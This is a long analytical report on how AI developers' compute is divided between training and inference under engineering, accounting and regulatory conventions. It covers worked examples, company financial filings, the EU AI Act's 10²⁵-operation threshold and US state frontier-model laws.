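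Casper and colleagues' rule gives different results from one based on whether the parameters change. They would exempt the compute spent on fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, which changes its parameters, but count the compute spent on testing its mathematical ability, which doesn't.

They warn that safety work can't be clearly separated from capability work, and that developers may present capability work as safety work, a practice known as "safetywashing". They would require developers to justify each exemption in a report that an auditor can check.

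An auditor would still face hard cases. A developer that runs AISI's kind of cyber test learns how dangerous its model is, but also how many tokens the model needs to do its best work. The successful attempts would also be good data for training models to hack. Even if the developer ran the test only to reduce risk, an auditor would have to check what it did with the results.

The compute spent on scoring in reinforcement learning is even harder to divide. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), one call to the judge returns a score for every criterion in a rubric. If nine criteria concerned accuracy and one concerned harmful content, the judge would read the same answer once for all ten. The call would not serve only to reduce risk, so all of its compute would count under Casper and colleagues' proposed principle.

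## How do accounting conventions change the reported split between training and inference?

A developer that reports its training and inference compute separately has to count rollouts, scoring, synthetic data and evaluation runs as one or the other, or leave them out. Engineers, analysts and accountants do this differently, so the reported inference share for the same chips over the same year can be 30% under one convention and 70% under another.

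### Five conventions

Engineers usually sort work by type of operation (the operations test). Analysts who study how AI companies use their chips more often apply the purpose test, so they count only serving as inference.

A narrower comparison is between serving and final training runs, meaning the pre-training and post-training that produced released models. It leaves out experiments, abandoned models and synthetic data. People use it whenever they compare the cost of training a well-known model with the cost of running it.

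A company can also classify compute by the cluster it runs on. If it keeps one cluster for training and another for serving customers, it can calculate the split from the size of each cluster without knowing what each chip did.

Another convention is to treat cost of revenue in a company's financial accounts as inference, and research and development (R&D) as training. Cost of revenue is the cost of delivering what customers bought, which for an AI company is mainly the computation that answers their requests. R&D covers work on new products, including training. However, accountants did not design these categories to measure computation.

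### One invented developer

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of GPU time in a year. Pre-training takes 15, reinforcement learning 20, generating synthetic data 10, evaluation runs 5, other experiments 10 and serving 40. Of the 20 units for reinforcement learning, 15 go into generating rollouts and 5 into updating the model.

| Convention | Units of inference | Units in the total | Inference share |
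|---|---|---|---|
| Type of operation | 40 + 15 + 10 + 5 = 70 | 100 | 70% |
| Hardware pool | 40 + 10 + 5 = 55 | 100 | 55% |
| Serving against final runs | 40 | 40 + 15 + 20 = 75 | 53% |
| Serving against final runs and synthetic data | 40 | 40 + 15 + 20 + 10 = 85 | 47% |
| Purpose | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Financial accounts | 30 | 100 | 30% |

The 53% and 47% figures differ only in whether synthetic data generation counts as training. A developer could defend counting it because the final model learned from that text and did not learn from anything in the evaluation runs or the other experiments.

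Counting all the other experiments as training gives the 70% figure. But experiments are often small versions of the same work, with their own rollouts and tests. If half of the 10 units spent on them went into generating text, the inference share by type of operation would be 75%.

The hardware-pool figure assumes that the developer writes synthetic data and runs evaluations on the customers' cluster when traffic is low. If the developer moved its rollouts there too, as the *ROSE* system allows, inference's share would rise to 70%. If it kept all development work on the training cluster, inference's share would fall to 40%. The chips would do the same work in all three cases. A count of machines also includes idle ones, so the underused serving GPUs in the *ROSE* test would count entirely as inference.

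The 30% figure is based on the assumption that 10 of the 40 serving units go to users of the product's free version. Those users pay nothing, so a company can leave the cost of answering their queries out of its cost of revenue.

The choice of convention can also change the reported trend in inference's share of compute. If the developer doubles its reinforcement learning the next year, from 20 units to 40, and changes nothing else, the total rises to 120 units. Counted by purpose, inference falls from 40% to 33% of the total, because serving still uses 40 units. Counted by type of operation, it rises slightly, from 70% to 71%, because 15 of the 20 extra units are rollouts.

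All these shares are in GPU time. In operations, generation would make up a smaller part.

### Final runs as a share of R&D spending

The invented developer spends 35 of its 60 development units, or 58%, on final runs. Real companies seem to spend a far smaller share, judging by Denain and Wu's estimates for three of them.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
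|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |
| Z.ai | Second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |

The R&D spending figures for the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, come from documents they published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier estimate. For final runs, Denain and Wu applied their cost formula to the number of operations used to train each released model. When a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's training only once.

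Companies pay for compute some months before releasing the resulting model, so Denain and Wu compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later. For MiniMax, they compared spending from the last quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025 with models released during 2025.

The choice of lag matters when spending is growing fast. If a company's spending grows fourfold a year, a 12-month window that starts one quarter later contains about 41% more spending. If MiniMax's spending had been growing that fast, comparing the same models with spending in calendar 2025 would have lowered its share from 22.6% to about 16%.

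Some other inputs are uncertain too. Denain and Wu estimate that one MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, cost between $5 million and $51 million, or 4% to 36% of the company's R&D compute spending. The 12.2% share without MiniMax's video models is a lower bound, because Denain and Wu removed those models from the final runs but left the experiments behind them in the R&D total.

Final runs probably took less than 12.3% of Z.ai's R&D compute. The company's R&D figure includes only fees paid to outside suppliers of compute, but Z.ai also owns some hardware, so a full count would be larger. Denain and Wu think the omission is small because Z.ai seems to rely mainly on outside suppliers.

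Their simulation also applies the same utilisation and rental price to every model in each trial, because they treat both as market conditions. An error in either assumption therefore shifts every model's cost in the same direction and doesn't average out.

Denain and Wu count rollouts from a released model's reinforcement learning as part of its final run, because they include post-training. They count synthetic data generation with the rest of R&D, even when a released model was trained on the data. Moving that generation into the final runs would raise all three shares, but the companies' published totals aren't enough to calculate by how much.

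### Why spending is not operations

Denain and Wu warn that their percentages are shares of spending, not compute. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so a dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer operations.

Suppose a dollar spent on final runs bought twice as many operations as a dollar spent on other R&D. Final runs would then account for (9.6 × 2) / (9.6 × 2 + 90.4), or about 18%, of OpenAI's R&D operations, compared with 37% for MiniMax and 22% for Z.ai. They would still be a minority at all three companies. The factor of two is invented, and the real factor should shrink as reinforcement learning takes up more of the final run, because rollouts also use chips inefficiently.

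The low share for final runs greatly affects any comparison of training with inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates, from reported figures, that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between R&D and inference (serving its products to about a billion users), and that R&D took more than half in 2024.

If final runs were still 9.6% of R&D in 2025, they took about 4.8% of all OpenAI's compute, while serving took 50%. Counting only serving and final runs, serving's share would be 50 / 54.8, or 91%. OpenAI could therefore report inference as 50% or 91% of its compute for that year, depending on whether it counted the rest of R&D. For the invented developer, the same change of convention raised the share only from 40% to 53%, because final runs took a much larger share of its compute.

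Summaries of these findings can also make the categories less clear. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* describes most of OpenAI's 2024 compute as going to experiments, not to inference or training runs. "Experiments" here means everything left after subtracting serving and final runs. Denain and Wu list synthetic data and basic research among these uses. Much of this work would probably count as inference if it were sorted by type of operation.

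### What Anthropic's accounts put where

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company submits before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) describes how Anthropic divided its compute costs in the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Cost of revenue covers running Claude for paying customers. R&D is mostly compute for training and research, and also includes Anthropic's internal use of its own models.

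Neither line includes free access to Claude, which Tom's Hardware estimates separately at up to $640 million for the first half of 2026. The free queries are presumably counted under sales and marketing, the third main cost line, since Tom's Hardware notes that compute appears in all three.

In that half-year, compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion. Cost of revenue was $2.38 billion, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. These figures can yield very different inference shares.

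| What "inference" means | Sum, in billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, out of all operating expenses | 2.38 / 16.98 | 14% |
| Serving paying customers, out of all compute | 2.38 / 8.95 | 27% |
| Serving paying customers and free users, out of all compute | (2.38 + 0.64) / 8.95 | 34% |
| The same, plus half of R&D compute | (2.38 + 0.64 + 2.97) / 8.95 | 67% |

The figure for operating expenses is the nine-month total minus the third quarter. The last row assumes that Anthropic, like the invented developer, uses half of its development compute to generate and evaluate text. Anthropic's real proportion could be much higher or lower. The breakdown doesn't list rollouts and synthetic data separately. They should fall under R&D because Anthropic produces them to develop models, so the accounts are closer to the purpose test than to the operations test.

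The first three shares are upper limits, because cost of revenue may include costs other than compute and $640 million is the most that free access could have cost.

Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai uses the cautious labels "R&D compute" and "non-R&D compute" and avoids the word "inference". It reports both as shares of total operating expenses, which also include staff and stock-based pay, so the shares are lower than they would be if calculated from compute alone, as the 14% and 27% in the table show.

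### Employees as users

Internal use is awkward to classify under every convention. When an employee asks Claude to write code for an experiment, the chips do the same work as they would for a customer, perhaps on the same machines. This is inference if compute is classified by type of operation, but development if it is classified by purpose and the code helps to make a model. When an employee in the legal department uses Claude, the purpose could be neither development nor serving customers.

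Accountants can reasonably put all the compute an AI company uses internally outside cost of revenue, because no customer paid for it. Someone who treats everything outside cost of revenue as training will then count a staff lawyer's questions to a chatbot as training compute.

The category may be growing quickly. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents is doubling roughly every month. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in four months, so an amount that is negligible in one set of accounts could be significant in the next. If employees' coding agents accounted for 4 of the invented developer's 10 units of experiments, the developer would report an inference share of 44% if it treated employees as users and 40% if it did not.

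Serving's share of Anthropic's compute fell from at most 44% in the first half of 2025 to at most 27% a year later, although revenue grew 14-fold. Spending on serving rose about 2.3-fold, while spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold, so growth in internal use could explain part of the fall. Tom's Hardware attributes the comparatively small rise in serving costs partly to a shortage of chips, since Anthropic reports that demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. With more chips, Anthropic could have served more customers, and serving's share would have been higher.

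### Shared chips and changing prices

Anthropic's filing says the company treats its Amazon Trainium chips, Google TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so there is no separate inference cluster whose hardware could be counted. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic assigns this capacity wherever it is most productive. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides the cost of the pool between training, research and serving.

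Anthropic recognises the expense as capacity becomes available, and it bought much of that capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The expense therefore didn't rise and fall with customer demand during the period. The company still has to charge idle chip hours to some expense line, which it chooses by a rule it hasn't disclosed.

Price differences add another difficulty. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), which covers the updated filing of November 2026, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter. The company blamed its operating loss mainly on $5 billion of capacity secured through short-term commitments, which cost much more than capacity under multi-year contracts. If Anthropic expensed all $5 billion in that quarter, about half of the $9.9 billion was for capacity at the higher prices.

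Suppose that 20 of the invented developer's 100 units came from short-term rentals at twice the usual price. The bill would then be 80 + 40 = 120. If the accountants charged the rentals to serving, serving would cost 20 + 40 = 60, or 50% of the total. If they charged them to development, serving would cost 40, or 33%. If they spread the extra cost over all the work, serving would stay at 40%. All three rules are defensible. Customer demand drives Anthropic to rent short-term capacity, which is a reason to charge the rentals to serving, but in a shared pool the expensive chips may have spent their time on rollouts.

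### Training as a cost of serving

Some analysts question whether R&D should be separate from the cost of serving. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) points out that model versions released within the previous six months brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Ordinary software companies also book development as R&D, but they can sell a product for several years after building it. If Anthropic must keep training new models to retain its customers, training looks more like a running cost.

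To test how much the classification matters, OnlyCFO moved half of Anthropic's R&D into cost of revenue. This lowered Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after cost of revenue, from about 85% to 55.5% for the first half of 2026. OnlyCFO acknowledges that the choice of one half is arbitrary. The exercise is about profit, but it also bears on compute, because cost of revenue covers answering requests with existing models and excludes the training needed to meet customers' demand for newer ones.

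Revenue per dollar of compute can cause similar confusion. Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar of compute and infrastructure expense in the second quarter and, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, $1.72 in the third. Sacra cautions that the ratio covers more than serving and isn't a gross margin. For the first half of 2026, revenue was $1.82 per dollar of all compute, but $6.84 per dollar of cost of revenue.

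### Comparing companies

OpenAI's inference share was about half in 2025, compared with Anthropic's 27% in the first half of 2026. Most of the gap comes from comparing different years and definitions of inference. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI covers serving all its users, including those who don't pay. Adding free access to Anthropic's figure for the first half of 2025 gives an inference share of up to (1.02 + 0.12) / 2.33, or 49%. On that basis, the two companies divided their compute in roughly the same way in 2025, though Anthropic's 49% is an upper limit for half a year and OpenAI's half is an estimate from reported figures for the whole year.

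OpenAI's own accounts are less useful for separating training from inference. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the journalist Ed Zitron reported OpenAI's audited results for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. The results show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, made up about 81% of its cost of revenue and close to half of its total costs. Neither percentage shows how much went to inference, because payments to a supplier don't show what the machines were used for. Cape Fear Advisors also notes that a company decides how to categorize each item in its own filings.

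Two companies can correctly classify the same computation differently. The SYNTH project called Gemini 2.5 Pro to help produce training data, and for Google those calls were serving. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If some of these customers were collecting text to train other models, as Anthropic alleged in February, part of Anthropic's serving compute was also another developer's training compute.

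One company's split between training and inference isn't enough to estimate the world's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If half of that went to serving, OpenAI's serving used 5–7.5% of the world total. An estimate of the global inference share would depend mostly on companies that the OpenAI and Anthropic figures don't cover.

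### What to ask of an inference share

A claim such as "inference is now 60% of compute" means different things depending on whose requests it counts. Paying customers, free users, employees and the developer's own training software can all send a model the same prompt. If the author can't say whether rollouts were counted as training or inference, the figure could describe a company with a large customer base or one that does a great deal of reinforcement learning.

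The meaning of the split depends on what the other 40% contains. If it is only final training runs, the total leaves out most R&D compute, so the split is a poor guide to how the company uses its chips. The unit also affects the split. Dollars depend on rental contracts, GPU-hours include idle machines, and operation counts give little weight to generated text.

A trend in the reported split may reflect a change in where the company runs its jobs or how it assigns shared costs. If a company moved rollouts to serving hardware between two reports, inference would appear to grow in a count by hardware pool even if every job stayed the same size. The date of a reported split also matters, since Anthropic's serving share fell by 17 percentage points in one year.

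Some developers may be unable to answer these questions because they never recorded what each job was for. Those that did could publish the compute used for each kind of work, as in the list for the invented developer, so that readers could calculate whichever share they needed.

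## What does the EU AI Act count as training compute?

Under the EU AI Act, which legal duties apply to a model depends partly on whether its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The Act gives little detail on how to calculate that total. In July 2025 the European Commission, which enforces these rules, published an interpretation that settles how to treat synthetic data, teacher models and evaluation runs but does not mention rollouts.

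### The presumption at 10²⁵ operations

The Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), regulators presume that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model then counts as having systemic risk. Its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market, must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

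According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can contest the presumption by showing, for example with benchmark results, that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk. It will consider how far the total exceeds the threshold, so the count still matters after a model has crossed it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

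Article 51(2) refers only to the cumulative amount of computation used for training. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the law's articles, counts the computation for any work meant to make a model more capable before deployment, and its examples are fine-tuning, pre-training and generating synthetic data. This criterion is close to the purpose test. Generating synthetic data takes only forward passes, so EU legislators had already decided to count some inference as training compute.

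### Two definitions of training compute

The European Commission's guidelines give "training compute" two meanings. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, or when a provider is checking whether its model belongs in that class, it is the cumulative compute used to train the model. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

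| Threshold | What it decides | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ operations | Whether a model that generates language, or images or video from text, is probably general-purpose | Direct contribution to updates |
| One third of the original model's training compute | Whether a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result | Depends on whether the model has systemic risk |
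| 10²⁵ operations | Whether regulators presume systemic risk | Cumulative |

The 10²³ figure is only an indication, so a model trained with 10²⁴ operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. The Commission's draft had set the figure at 10²², according to *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird. The Commission explains that it based the draft figure partly on small research models trained by academic and non-profit groups, which it came to see as unrepresentative.

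Suppose a developer spends 0.8 × 10²³ operations on training a small model and 0.4 × 10²³ on generating private synthetic data for it. The cumulative total is 1.2 × 10²³, but the generating model's forward passes arguably don't contribute directly to the small model's updates. On that reading, the small model's training compute is 0.8 × 10²³, and it would fall outside the rules under the indicative criterion.

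The rule for modified models raises a similar question about whether reinforcement learning rollouts count. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it compares its own compute with a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk. A company might use 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations to update such a model and 1.0 × 10²⁴ to generate the rollouts, the usual ratio when a model trains once on every token. It would become the provider, with all the duties for systemic risk, only if the rollouts count.

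### What the cumulative count includes

As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines give no complete list of what counts, because the methods are too varied and change too fast.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider that trains a model on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible should count the forward passes that generated the data, including the part it discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts all 100, because it could not have selected the 10 without them. For a pipeline like REWIRE, which kept a tenth of its text, this rule makes the compute for generation about eight times the compute for training the student, compared with 0.8 times if only the kept text counted.

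The rule applies regardless of who ran the generating model. If the text that GPT-4o wrote for phi-4 is private, Microsoft would apparently have to include the compute OpenAI used to generate it. Epoch AI estimates that this generation took a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. Including it would raise phi-4's total to about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold.

A provider that builds on existing parameters must also count the compute used to produce them, whether it merges several models or starts training from a single model. The cumulative total for DeepSeek-R1 would include the compute used to pre-train its base model, and the total for the Indian-language model that Raj and colleagues trained would include the compute from Nvidia's original training run.

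The Commission also lists compute that providers may leave out, and warns that the list may change.

| What a provider may leave out | Reason or condition |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluation runs and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | The work must be purely diagnostic and not enhance capabilities |
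| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No further condition |
| Training a reward model, or a value function that predicts future rewards | No further condition |
| Recomputing results of the forward pass during training | Developers do this to save memory |

Discarded samples are hard to distinguish from failed experiments. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, all 100 count, but if it discards the whole batch and starts again with a better prompt, none of them count. Many projects fall between these cases, with several rounds of generation that each contribute a little text to the final corpus.

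Discarded training runs raise the same problem. The *CantoneseLLM v2* team learned which learning rate worked from seven runs that it discarded, so a provider could treat such runs as exploratory research and leave them out. But the Commission counts discarded samples because the developer needed them to find the good ones, and by the same reasoning the seven runs would count too. Most readers would probably exclude them, since the runs never changed the released model's parameters.

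Whether evaluation runs are exempt depends on how the developer uses the results. If a model trains on transcripts of successful attempts at a coding test, those transcripts are private synthetic data, and the compute used to generate them counts as training compute. The compute used to fine-tune a model to refuse criminal requests also counts, although Casper and colleagues would exempt it.

### Rollouts and the running of reward models

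The annex on training compute does not mention rollouts or running a reward model. Providers have to use the general rule and the cases the European Commission does discuss to infer whether this compute counts.

There are several reasons to count rollouts in the cumulative total. Developers generate them to make a model more capable before release, which is the test in recital 111. Rollouts also closely resemble private synthetic data, since in both cases a model generates text with forward passes and a model then learns from it, so it would be odd to count text that a teacher wrote for a student but not text that the student wrote for itself. None of the exclusions fits rollouts. By analogy with synthetic data, the count would also include rollouts that never reach an update, such as the groups that DAPO discards.

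The definition for ordinary models is less clear. Arguably, only the forward and backward passes of the update contribute directly to the update, and rollouts supply the text. But the update uses the probabilities that the model recorded while writing each answer, so rollouts are more closely linked to the update than synthetic data from another model. The guidelines give no way to decide whether rollouts count.

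For a run like R1-Zero, the answer makes no practical difference to whether it crosses the 10²⁵-operation threshold, because all of its reinforcement learning probably took about 0.4% as many operations as pre-training. The answer matters for developers whose reinforcement learning takes at least a tenth as many operations as pre-training.

The exclusion for reward models covers the compute used to train them. Scoring a rollout helps produce the next update to the model being trained, so it should count under the general rule. The Commission divides a teacher model's compute in the same way, excluding the compute used to train the teacher but including the compute used to run it to write private training text.

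A teacher can also process existing text to supply its probabilities to a student. This contributes to the student's capabilities, though it isn't clearly synthetic data generation. Counting the compute it uses would put the invented student discussed earlier over the threshold, even if the teacher's training compute were excluded.

The Commission lets providers leave out the training of a parent model "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". Read literally, this could let a provider whose model learns from its own earlier outputs leave out that model's pre-training. That would contradict the instruction to include any compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. The more sensible reading is that distillation from an earlier version doesn't make a provider count the same training twice.

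### A model on either side of the line

Suppose a provider plans a model with the following compute, in units of 10²⁴ operations, so that the threshold is 10.

| Work | Operations (10²⁴) | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.5 | Counts |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | 0.8 | Counts |
| Rollouts | 1.2 | Not mentioned, probably counts |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | 0.9 | Counts |
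| Total | 10.4 | Above the threshold |

Rollouts take more operations than updates here because the provider discards many rollouts. These figures imply that the model trains on a little over a fifth of the tokens it generates, assuming one training pass per kept token.

The total depends on facts that have nothing to do with what the model can do, and on how the provider reads the rules.

| Case | Total (10²⁴) | Above 10? |
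|---|---|---|
| Everything counts | 10.4 | Yes |
| The synthetic data is publicly accessible | 9.5 | No |
| The synthetic data is private, and rollouts don't count | 9.2 | No |
| The synthetic data is public, and rollouts don't count | 8.3 | No |
| The synthetic data is public, and a reward model as large as the trained model reads every rollout once | 10.7 | Yes |

The chips do the same work in the first four cases. The European Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data, but doesn't say when the data has to become public or whether a provider can leave out data that it published itself. The reason for the exclusion fits text that a developer found on the web better than text that the developer generated, though the wording covers both.

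The last row depends on the size of the reward model. Reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one, so a reward model the same size as the model generating the samples adds 1.2. A reward model a quarter of that size would add 0.3 and make the total 9.8.

Providers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. An estimate of 10.4 therefore allows a true total between 7.3 and 13.5, and an estimate of 9.5 allows one between 6.7 and 12.4. The differences between the cases in the table are all smaller than this margin.

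A provider whose true total is 10.4 could report anything from 8.0 to 14.9 and stay within the margin. The Commission describes the margin as an allowance for the difficulty of estimating, especially before training is complete, so a provider isn't entitled to subtract 30% from its best estimate. The Commission also expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties. But a provider whose honest estimate is 8.0 would not notify the Commission.

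Providers must report the total to two significant figures, so 10.4 × 10²⁴ becomes 1.0 × 10²⁵. The total would then appear to equal the threshold when it actually exceeds it, and the Act's presumption applies only above the threshold.

### Applying the formulas to generated text

The European Commission describes two approaches to the estimate. The hardware-based approach multiplies four quantities:

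C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of GPUs, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is their peak speed and U is their average utilisation. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its two worked examples of this formula, which is high even for pre-training and far too high for generating text.

At 4% utilisation, about what R1-Zero seems to have achieved, the example's 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations for rollouts would take about 8.4 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s. If the provider entered those hours with 50% utilisation, the formula would give 15 × 10²⁴ operations for the rollouts alone. The provider therefore needs to measure utilisation separately for sampling. The guidelines don't define utilisation either, and common monitoring tools report the share of time in which a GPU is busy at all, which can be close to 100% while the chip does very little arithmetic.

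The architecture-based approach counts passes through the model:

C = number of forward passes made during training × number of operations per full pass

A full pass is a forward pass plus its backward pass. The formula works for pre-training, but it triples the count for rollouts, which the model generates using only forward passes.

In the example, the formula would raise the rollouts from 1.2 to 3.6 and the total from 10.4 to 12.8. The total for the version with public synthetic data would rise from 9.5 to 11.9, crossing the threshold. If the provider also applied the formula to the private synthetic data, the total of 12.8 would rise to 14.6.

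The Commission probably didn't intend this. In the sentence introducing the formula, it multiplies the number of full passes, not forward passes. A provider that followed that sentence would avoid the tripling but would get 8.3, because generating rollouts and synthetic data involves no full passes. To get 10.4, it has to add the generated tokens separately, at about two operations per parameter, which the freedom to choose a method allows.

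For large dense language models, the guidelines simplify the calculation to C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula ignores the work of comparing each token with the text before it. A footnote says this is safe if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context, a condition nearly any language model meets. The 4-billion-parameter model in *Trust the Critic More* meets it by a factor of more than a million at 13,600 tokens, yet at that length the comparisons already double the operations needed to generate a token. The formula would therefore give too low a total for a provider that trains on long reasoning or agent transcripts.

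The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, so an 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit one. Operations that recompute forward-pass results don't count, but they occupy the chips, so a provider using the hardware formula has to subtract them.

### Estimating before pre-training begins

The European Commission expects a provider to estimate the cumulative compute before it starts the large pre-training run, because companies have to plan and allocate compute in advance (recital 112). If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks at most. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use.

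In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) inferred that developers would typically be sure whether a model will cross the Act's compute threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run. They had little public information about how companies plan. They recommended that a company give notice when it has allocated its compute, a fuller notice after training, and another when the model is final. They noted that regulators would learn little about risk from the early notice, because there is no trained model to examine yet.

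The rule suits pre-training, where a developer fixes the size of the model and the amount of data in advance. Reinforcement learning is harder to predict because answers often get longer as a model improves, and the number of rollouts that a method discards depends on how difficult the problems are for the model. In the example, the provider would have to forecast the 1.2 for rollouts before it had a model to sample from. In the version with public synthetic data, the total would cross the threshold if that figure rose by more than 0.5.

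Work after release can also raise the total. The Commission tells providers to monitor compute throughout the model's lifecycle, and it treats the provider's later development as part of the same model. If the provider in the example released the model at 9.5 and then added 0.6 of further reinforcement learning for an update, the total would be 10.1 and the provider would have to notify the Commission. Recital 111 refers to activities prior to deployment, which could suggest that the count stops at release, but the two texts are compatible if each update counts as preparation for its own deployment.

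If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model as a systemic risk and fine the provider. The duties then apply from when the model met the condition.

### Distilled models from the same provider

When a provider distils its own model, the resulting student may not count as a separate model. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with its large pre-training run, and anything the provider develops downstream of that run, before or after release, to be part of the same model. It takes this broad view because distillation, quantisation (storing parameters at lower precision) and merging parameters make it difficult to tell where one model ends and another begins.

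On one reading, a student with its own large pre-training run starts its own lifecycle. The hypothetical student in the earlier example trained on 20 trillion tokens, which looks like a pre-training run. The exclusion for parent models supports this reading. If every student counted as the same model as its teacher, the teacher's training would be part of the total, and the exclusion would have little purpose.

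On the other reading, the student is a development downstream of the teacher's run, since the provider could not have made it without the teacher. It would then share the teacher's classification, however little compute its own training took. In support of this reading, the European Commission names distillation as a technique that a provider may use to develop a model. But the lifecycle rule doesn't mention students with a large pre-training run of their own.

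The difference is largest for a student that adds almost no compute, for example because it trained alongside its teacher and used the same forward passes. If its own training takes 0.24 × 10²⁵ operations and the provider assigns the shared passes to the teacher, the student is far below the threshold when counted as a separate model. If it counts as part of the teacher's lifecycle, the provider has all the systemic-risk duties for it. These may not add much work, because the provider has to assess the teacher anyway and can assess the whole family together.

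The lifecycle rule covers work done by the provider or on its behalf. If another company distils the same teacher, its student is a separate model with its own compute total. Two nearly identical students could have different legal duties because different companies trained them.

### Enforcement and the age of the threshold

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An amendment to the Act in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, did not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models.

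The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information that August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. It describes one set of requests about safety, security and outside evaluation, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. It does not list training compute among the subjects, so these requests don't show how strictly the AI Office will check a provider's count.

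The 10²⁵ threshold appears to have stayed the same through 2026, although the Commission can change it without a new law. Erben and colleagues had recommended raising it to 10²⁶ because the existing threshold would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also suggested reviewing it twice a year. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

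## What do American and other laws and industry guidance count?

California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and describe the total in almost identical words. Their definitions mention fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data, distillation, reward models or evaluation runs, and they include no method for calculating the total. The main industry guidance, from the Frontier Model Forum, covers the method in more detail but leaves out most of those activities.

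### The shared definition

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three apply to developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". Developers must publish a report when they release a frontier model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties.

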